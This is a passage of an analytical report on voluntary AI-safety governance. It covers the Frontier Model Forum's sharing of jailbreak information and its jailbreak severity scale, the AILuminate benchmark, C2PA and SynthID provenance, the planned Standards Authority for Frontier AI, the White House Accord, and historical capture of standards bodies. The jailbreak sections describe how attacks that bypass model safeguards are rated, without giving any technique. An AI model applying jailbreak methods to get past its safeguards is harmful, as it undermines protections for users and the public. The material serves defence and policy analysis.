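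Much of this work records what members already do or think. The Forum describes its 2024 brief on security as a baseline of current practice, and its 2025 brief on biological thresholds as an account of an emerging consensus. Such records help smaller developers that want to catch up, but they do not show that the Forum changed anyone's practices or views.

The Forum published its first brief on what safety frameworks should contain in November 2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs a few months after the brief, but they had already promised to do so at the Seoul summit. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering these frameworks, and it may have influenced their wording, but it would be hard to show that any of the six companies has one because of the Forum.

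Hacking is a better test because the Forum has given advice on it and its members still differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) observed that every member had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Five months later, Anthropic's revised policy had no threshold for hacking, unlike OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic may have good reasons for handling the danger elsewhere, but the Forum could not have insisted on a threshold even if its other five members had wanted one.

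A test that the Forum helped to fund is the clearest case of an output in use. In late 2023, the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded about $9.2 million in two rounds of grants. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the research group SecureBio on how to solve practical problems in virus research. Anthropic, a Forum member, ran the test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it was already testing for biological risks and nobody required it to add this test.

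### Warnings that rivals share

In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities, for instance in hacking or in acting without human control. The flaws include *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards.

The agreement is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. This is plausible, because if one company learns that a trick defeats its filters, a rival with similar filters can test for the same weakness the same day. But the Forum does not name any flaw that a member fixed because of another member's warning. The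 exchange is also confidential, so outsiders cannot count the warnings or find out whether a member withheld one.

Companies have also found a commercial use for this channel. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one against its owner's terms. Copying is partly a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. It also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to official estimates that the newspaper attributes to an unnamed source. Each company therefore gains by cooperating, and nobody needs to enforce the arrangement.

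A developer has less reason to tell its rivals that its agents have broken into someone else's system, and a voluntary agreement does not require it to. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which it treats as a formal notification.

The Forum wants to extend the exchange to other frontier developers, starting with a pilot. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information companies may share under competition and export-control law.

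### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's most specific attempt at a shared standard is a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It released version 1.0 in November 2026. These jailbreaks range from ones that produce little of practical use to ones that would let an attacker do serious damage. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws.

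The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a shared method for rating jailbreaks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The paper explains that, without a common method, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones.

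Anthropic had already proposed a similar scale, with four closely matching measures, in early July, when Claude Fable 5 returned after the American government's export controls (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The company wanted to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing how dangerous a jailbreak was.

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak's four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops at 0.

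That last rule makes the rating depend on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that only found it would rate 0, even though the model's behavior would be the same. The approach is sensible, but two assessors can agree on a rating only if they agree on what attackers could already do.

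The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar ratings, but says it will test this. It is taking public comments until 21 December. Still, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly supported a text only about four months after Anthropic's draft. But a company gives up very little by accepting a rating scale. Members would be more likely to fight over a deadline for fixing serious jailbreaks, which the announcement does not set.

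### How AILuminate grades a system

MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a risky request, and gives each system a public grade. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy violations and bad specialist advice.

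The full set contains 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official grade, because a developer that knew those prompts could train its model to pass them without making it safer in general. Several language models trained for the purpose then classify each answer by whether it violates the benchmark's rules. Hiring people to review so many answers would be too expensive, but the automated classifications contain mistakes.

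Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the results of smaller, openly available models.

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times its share |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times its share |
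| Poor | More than three times its share |

Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 240 of 12,000 answers, or 2%, and a new chatbot does so in 150, or 1.25%. The chatbot has 0.625 times as many violations as the reference system, so it is graded Good. It would need fewer than 120 violations to be Very good and fewer than 12 to be Excellent. If the automated judges wrongly flagged 12 answers from a system with no violations, it would miss the Excellent grade.

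If better open models later brought the reference down to 80 violations, the same chatbot would have 1.875 times as many and would drop to Fair. So the relative scale becomes stricter as the industry improves, without a vote by the members. But a customer can't tell from a grade of "Good" how many harmful answers to expect.

MLCommons grades systems made by some of the companies that fund it, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first results do not appear simply to favour these companies. No system was graded Excellent. Claude and small models from Google and Microsoft were graded Very good, while Meta's largest model and OpenAI's GPT-4o were graded only Good. The one system graded Poor came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group. But members also help choose the hazards and the boundaries between grades, and the results cannot show whether an independent body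 would have made stricter choices.

AILuminate would be little help in deciding whether to restrict a model like Astra. It measures how a system responds to ordinary users, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A chatbot could refuse every hidden test prompt and still be able to break into a well-defended network.

### Signed records and hidden watermarks

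The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has gone further than the Forum or MLCommons in building something that other companies can put into their products. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded it in 2021. Its specification, which users see under the name Content Credentials, lets a file carry a record of where it came from:

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a record of what it did to the file.
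2. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the coalition's trust list.

The trust list prevents a forger from simply signing a fake photograph as "Canon". To have its signatures recognised, a company must show that its product meets the coalition's requirements. A valid signature proves who made the claim and that the file has not changed since, but not that the claim is true. For example, somebody could use a trusted camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

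The larger weakness is that the record is easy to lose. A screenshot contains none of it, and many websites discard such data when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, complete with Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see this. The test used only one video, but several of the platforms belonged to coalition companies, including Meta, that had helped write the specification.

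Google's SynthID, a single-vendor alternative, hides a signal in the content itself by slightly changing the pixels of a picture, the sound of a recording or the choice of words in a text. A detector then looks for the pattern. The signal often survives compression or a screenshot, though heavy editing can destroy it. Google said it had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025. That figure shows how quickly one company can introduce a standard across its own products, but it doesn't measure how many people ever checked a mark.

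| | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the method | The coalition's members | Google |
| Where the information is | In a signed record attached to the file | In the content itself |
| What it can show | The signer, the tools used and the edits made | That a tool using SynthID produced the content |
| Can it vouch for a real photograph? | Yes, if the camera signs it | No |
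| Typical failure | A platform or user removes the record | Heavy editing weakens the signal |

Google uses both SynthID and Content Credentials, which complement each other. Neither can identify an image from a generator that adds no marks, so a missing mark is no evidence that a picture is real. Anyone can write software to read Content Credentials, but SynthID users depend on Google for a reliable detector.

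### What Appia is supposed to add

Appia would let companies check whether AI products meet laws and standards that others have written. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic, Amazon or Meta. Appia's specifications will include testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and a way of classifying the components of an AI system. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia "will develop" them, so they were still only planned when OpenAI helped to found the organisation.

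The plan depends on reusing evidence. Each company would assess only the parts relevant to its own role, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*. For example, if a software firm built an appointment assistant for hospitals on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would supply evidence about the model, the firm would test what it had added, and the hospital would check how its staff use the product. Without the scheme, the firm might have to test the model again for every customer.

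Reuse would save a lot of money, but a single mistake would spread to every product built on the model. Shared vetting of users carries a similar risk. Appia's members also include Nemko, which sells testing and certification. Such firms know how assessments work in practice, and they would profit from rules that require more of them.

### Advice, tests, shared data and duties

| Kind of output | Examples | What a company loses by ignoring it |
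|---|---|---|
| Advice | The Forum's briefs and technical reports, and its scale for jailbreaks | Nothing under the Forum's published conditions |
| Tests | AILuminate and the Virology Capabilities Test | A grade or result that customers or regulators might ask for |
| Shared data | The Forum's confidential warnings and C2PA's signed records | Useful information, or a way to prove where its files came from |
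| Binding duties | The Forum's fees and participation; C2PA's requirements for signers | Its membership, or recognition of its signatures |

Appia does not yet fit in any row of the table. Its specifications would be tests, which could become binding if a regulator or a large customer required them.

None of the duties in the last row requires a developer to delay a model or add a safeguard. C2PA's trust list comes closest to a sanction, because a camera maker removed from it can no longer sign pictures that other companies' software will recognise. But the list gives the coalition power only over companies that want to sign files, and a social platform can strip the records without being on the list. The Information reports that three of the Forum's six members plan to set up another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

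## What would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI do?

The Authority would do work that the Forum does not, such as deciding who is qualified to audit a developer. Its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first wanted a federal agency to supervise this work. By September 2026 they were planning to go ahead without one, which left them no obvious way to bind a company that refused to cooperate.

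### How the plan lost its supervisor

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), released on 25 June, proposed an early version of the idea, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department as supervisor. FARO could pay market salaries because it would be private, and its staff could still hold security clearances. The paper links to the April article in which Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI.

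FARO's first audits would have been narrow. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and once a year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed it. Google calls this a "procedural" audit. Two companies with very different rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic have on hacking, could both pass. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once FARO had standards to judge them by. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report became final and went to FARO in confidence. The organizations Google cites as examples, including the brokers' regulator FINRA, write binding rules, but Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

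On 14 July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in his own name, also modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

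Accounts differ on how long before release developers would hand over their models. TechCentral quotes Hassabis as asking for models "up to 30 days before release", while Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days. Under the wording TechCentral quotes, a developer could comply by handing over its model two days before release.

Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of AI catastrophe, complained that the proposal contains no plan for models that turn out to be dangerous (quoted in Zvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). Soares overstates the point if the body could coordinate a slowdown, but a voluntary body could only ask companies to slow down. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical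 case for starting with a voluntary scheme and asked for a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

Among rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it important. But no report names Microsoft or Musk's xAI as a founder of the Authority.

Three days after the essay, as Nguyen and colleagues note, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* describes an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. The plan would have given a larger part in setting standards to the AI companies and to Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking. The AI companies wanted more predictable treatment. The government had just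 shut down Anthropic's best models for a time, and OpenAI had significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Nobody had explained which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do about developers whose shares it did not yet oversee.

The White House also drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry. It may have grown out of Bessent's plan, though the reports do not establish a connection. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Stan reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. These explanations may both be true, since officials who already disliked the order could have cited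 the two executives' opposition.

Zuckerberg and Huang had both questioned the need for new AI rules. On 14 September Huang called predictions of an AI catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He may well believe this, but Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

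According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. Meta and Nvidia are also part of that industry, so they could delay federal supervision by continuing to disagree. The three companies went ahead with a smaller group. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a standards body, and nine days later The Information reported its provisional name and the decision to start without the government. Some of those involved still hope for a relationship with the government later.

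### Four jobs, and how much each would change

The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. These testers now negotiate access with each developer separately, so common terms would save them time and make their results easier to compare. It is unclear from the reports whether a developer would have to give testers access or only treat fairly those it chose to invite.

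It would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the health website, such a guideline could have specified how soon the company should notify the Australian government and what to include. The members would probably find this the easiest of the four jobs to agree on, though a guideline alone would not make a company report an incident that nobody else had noticed.

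The third job is to define how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made. OpenAI and Anthropic have both pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Commentators have argued over whether OpenAI's scheme fulfils that pledge, partly because nobody has specified which documents, systems and meetings such access includes. If the Authority listed them, companies could no longer interpret the pledge however suits them, but it would be binding only if breaking it had consequences. Stan notes that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers.

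Finally, the Authority would set qualifications for the people and firms that audit developers. Minimum qualifications would rule out the worst candidates, but a developer could still pick the most lenient qualified auditor. Only a rule on who assigns auditors to companies could prevent this, and no such rule has been reported.

The working group considered people from both American parties and from AI research for senior posts. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for chair, and two former White House officials for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who served under Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who served under Biden. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists.

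The field is so small that two possible scientific advisers to the Authority have potential conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, one of the four organisations that assess OpenAI from inside, so she could end up advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies. Paul Christiano advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are obvious choices for their expertise, and if the Authority excluded everyone with such ties, it might struggle to find anyone who understood the tests.

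### What the founders had not settled

The founders had not decided who could join or which companies the standards would cover. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so whoever controls it at the start could also decide which models it covers. According to 李, nobody expected the first round to include Meta or many of the developers that release *open models*, which anyone can download. The standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

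Leaving out open models would be a serious gap. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, or withdraw it, but it cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. The last useful moment to test an open model is therefore before its release, when the Authority would have no agreement with the developer. Including open models would also be difficult because many of their developers are small or foreign. Some critics told The Information that the Authority could become a barrier to entry for them, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel.

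The working group also disagreed about whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI already tests some frontier models, but several members thought it had too few resources and wanted the Authority to do more. CAISI was in a weak position to object. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in disputes between government departments.

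CAISI and the Authority could reach different verdicts on the same model. CAISI can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign states attack computer networks, which a private body without government ties may not be able to see. The Authority's staff might know more about the newest training methods. It would be sensible for CAISI to handle tests that need secret information and for the Authority to handle the rest, but the group had not agreed on any division of the work.

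One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions to respond to public worry. There is some support for this suspicion, since the Forum's members have never had to delay a model because of its advice.

### The White House Accord and the position in December

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It runs to 308 words. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four commitments:

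1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, for instance for the ability to help with biological weapons or to break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee both sets of reports and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

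The signatories also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this promise may make cooperation on safety less risky under antitrust law, and so could matter more than the four commitments, which go little further than the leading developers' existing promises.

The Accord creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise the companies and provides no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows that it may later "make sense to codify these steps". David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under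 discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The Accord's signatories agreed to some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

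The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December, but it was not yet late, since its founders had hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the companies keep to the Accord's timetable, they will hire their auditors before the Authority can decide which auditors are qualified. It would then have to approve auditors already at work or tell its own members to replace them.

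The Accord also includes a wider group than the Authority, since Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. If the six signatories write standards at their regular meetings while three of them write others at the Authority, developers could face two sets of rules on the same subject. Alternatively, the signatories could use the meetings to reach the consensus that the White House had asked for, and the Authority could do the technical work. Neither the companies nor the government has publicly chosen between these options. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were still calling for tighter guardrails.

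### How Thomas's version would work

Thomas published his detailed design on 30 July, while the government was still considering a supervised body. The design answers most of the questions the Authority's founders left open, but it requires an act of Congress.

| Proposal | Government supervisor | Whom it would cover | Could it stop a release? | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | A federal department | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Google does not spell this out | Industry |
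| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government | Developers of frontier models, including foreign and open ones | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass | Mostly industry |
| Bessent's plan | The SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The planned Authority | None | Undecided | No such power reported | Not reported |
| Thomas's SRO | An agency built out of CAISI | Every frontier developer, with separate rules for open and foreign models | Yes | Providers of computing power, through a levy |

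Thomas would start by covering any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of models reach. Google would use the same figure as a placeholder. Both want to replace it with a test of what a model can do, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. Google would let FARO write that test, whereas Thomas would reserve the job for the supervising agency and let the agency add companies that have structured themselves to stay just outside the rules.

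Thomas thinks the best way to motivate the SRO is for the agency to threaten to write a rule itself if the SRO does not produce an adequate one by a deadline. An industry body has little reason to keep improving its rules once it has met its minimum legal duties, but its members would rather draft a new rule themselves than have officials do it. The Authority's founders currently face no such threat, because the White House has shown little interest in writing rules.

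The two designs differ in enforcement. Suppose an outside tester finds, ten days before release, that a developer's new model can attack hospital computers. The Authority might have standards for the test and for reporting the result, but nothing in the reported plan would require the developer to delay the release. Under Thomas's design, the model could not be used, even inside the company, until it passed the required tests. The developer could dispute the finding, first in a settlement process and then in a formal hearing. It could then appeal to the SRO's board, the agency, and finally a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties such as additional testing, while the agency would focus on large fines and suspending models already in use.

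This would need far more money than the Forum has ever had. Thomas assumes that one good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, the Forum's entire revenue of $3 million would pay for three. He would raise the money through a levy on computing, within limits set by Congress. If the SRO needed $200 million a year and five developers shared the cost equally, one that threatened to leave would put $40 million at risk. A 1% levy on $20 billion of computing would also raise $200 million. A developer that bought a tenth of the computing would bear about $20 million of that, and could avoid paying only by buying less. The levy would also reach companies that use foreign and open models on American computers. It works less well against Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because they sell computing as well as develop models, and so would hand over much of the money themselves.

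Thomas would apply the rules to foreign developers by barring American cloud providers from offering a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. The agency would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Any company that deployed one would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that determined individuals could still get hold of an unregistered model. However, businesses account for most use and are easier to regulate.

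Thomas also describes a route that does not have to wait for Congress to act. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. The Authority could become the developers' body under such an agreement without much redesign. Federal contracts would then give its members a reason to comply, though a company that sold little to the government could still ignore the guidelines.

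### Can a private body hold this much power?

Keeping a product off the market is an exercise of public power, and American law limits how far Congress may give such power to private organisations. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have suggested that the supervising agency must also be able to change them. Thomas thinks giving the SRO sole responsibility for enforcement would raise the same problem. His design therefore lets the agency approve and change rules, hear appeals and act directly against a developer.

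Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises an objection that this supervision does not remove. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued in a court brief that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His case rests on the Appointments Clause, which governs how people come to hold federal office:

1. FINRA's staff enforce federal law, conduct examinations and write regulations.
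2. Only officers appointed under the Constitution may exercise real executive power, and the president must be able to remove them.
3. Nobody appointed FINRA's staff in that way.
4. FINRA's arrangement is therefore unconstitutional, and a copy of it for AI would be too.

The dispute depends on whether close supervision makes the SRO only an assistant to the agency. If the agency makes every important decision, Thomas can reply that the SRO's staff only prepare the agency's work. But he also wants the SRO to be independent. He argues that presidents can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, and he values a private board because the president cannot remove its members. Morgan objects to the board for the same reason. Making its members presidential appointees would answer Morgan's objection but would remove the protection from political pressure that Thomas wants.

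The objection is weak against the Authority as its founders now plan it, because a voluntary private body would not exercise public power. The objection would become relevant if Congress later gave the Authority's rules the force of law.

TechCentral reports that in a June essay Amodei called instead for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would avoid Morgan's objection if its leaders were appointed as the Constitution requires. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency everything he wants from an SRO, including industry funding and freedom from slow rulemaking procedures. He doubts it ever would, because Congress does not pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year.

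## Who captures a standards body, and what prevents it?

A private body can pay AI experts what they would earn in industry, but the companies that fund it may also gain control of it. They can do so without bribery or even a majority of the members. In three well-documented disputes from other industries, companies packed a meeting with supporters, used a committee post against a competitor, and pushed a very long text through a fast procedure.

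### Three ways to capture a standard

Members can keep the rules so weak that no member has to change anything. Large members can make the rules too expensive for small rivals to follow. One company can also supply the text and the experts, so that the standard suits its own products even if nobody meant to exclude anyone. All three are hard to prove because each can look like honest disagreement about safety.

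| Method | How it might show in an AI standard | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the rules weak | The capability threshold sits just above every member's best model | The models may really be safe enough |
| Raising rivals' costs | Every release needs an audit that costs the same for a small developer as for a large one | A small developer's model can be just as dangerous |
| Supplying the text and experts | The tests and definitions match those one member already uses | That member may have the best method |

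Audit requirements can hurt smaller rivals. If each release needed a $5 million audit, the audit would cost 0.01% of a year's revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but 5% for one earning $100 million. Thresholds can hurt rivals too. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may be a case of members keeping rules weak. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) cites an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon shaped the code, and that it became much weaker on copyright and discrimination. It is hard to know what the code would have contained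 without the lobbying, or whether some of the deleted duties were unworkable.

One member of a consortium can supply the text of a shared standard. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks, for example, closely follows Anthropic's earlier draft. Anthropic may simply have had a good idea first, but its rivals would now rate jailbreaks by criteria it chose.

A company that writes its own standard can change it without its competitors' agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can weaken the company's safety framework. But a company's own standard raises rivals' costs only if a customer, an insurer or a legislature makes them follow it. Legislators have already borrowed from developers' frameworks, so a company can influence its rivals' legal duties without joining a standards committee.

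Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That would leave no committee to capture, but only because each developer would already control the rules meant to constrain it.

### How steel makers kept out plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it to the next edition. Plastic was cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit, though the fear that it would give off toxic fumes in a fire had some scientific basis.

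One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 new members and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products.

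Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic, and few had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to intervene because the steel makers had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. In 1988, eight years after the vote, the US Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's defence that it had only been trying to influence legislation (*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*).

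An AI body that let anyone join shortly before a vote would have the same weakness. A large developer could enrol its customers, its suppliers and the start-ups it has invested in. The fire association now requires 180 days of membership before someone can vote at such meetings. The rule makes packing a meeting slower and easier to notice, but a company that plans far enough ahead can still do it.

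### How a committee post became a weapon

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety rules for boilers. Its code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

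John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and then sent ASME a letter asking whether a device could include a time delay. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply himself. ASME's rules let him do so without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, as long as the reply was "unofficial".

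The reply, on ASME's letterhead, warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays as such. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and he helped draft a crucial sentence of that letter too.

Hydrolevel sued, and both McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled. ASME continued to contest the case, arguing that it had not approved or profited from what its volunteers did. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The ruling gives a standards body a financial reason to watch its committees.

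McDonnell & Miller didn't have to change the code because two people friendly to the company could interpret it. AI standards will leave much more to interpretation. For example, a rule might require "adequate" elicitation, and a subcommittee member from one developer could advise an auditor, without the governing board's knowledge, that a rival's method falls short.

### How Microsoft's format became an international standard

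By 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a standard for office documents, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Microsoft had its own format, Office Open XML. Many governments were considering whether to require an open standard. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted Microsoft's format and submitted it to ISO under a fast-track procedure. The text was about 6,000 pages long, and national standards bodies had five months to vote on it.

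Approval required two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be negative. The proposal failed both tests in September 2007. Only 17 of 32 participating countries approved it (53%), five fewer than needed, and 18 of all 69 votes were negative (26%).

Some of the dispute took place inside the national bodies. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee just before its vote and swung it in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, which Microsoft said was against its policy. The Swedish institute cancelled the result because one company had voted more than once, not because companies had joined at the last minute to vote for a business partner, which the rules allowed.

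Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 and had five days to deal with about a thousand distinct comments. They voted on most of them in bulk, without discussing each one. Countries could then change their votes, and the format passed with 24 of 32 participating countries in favour (75%) and 10 of 71 votes against (14%). Norway switched to yes although most of its committee objected, and 13 of the committee's members later resigned. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

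These events don't prove that Microsoft bought the standard. IBM lobbied hard on the other side, the revisions addressed some of the objections, and users had good reason to want the format of their files documented. But Microsoft had written most of the text and understood it better than its reviewers did. AI developers would have a similar advantage over a standards committee, because they know how their models behave and can choose which results to show.

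### Are the leading AI companies forming a cartel?

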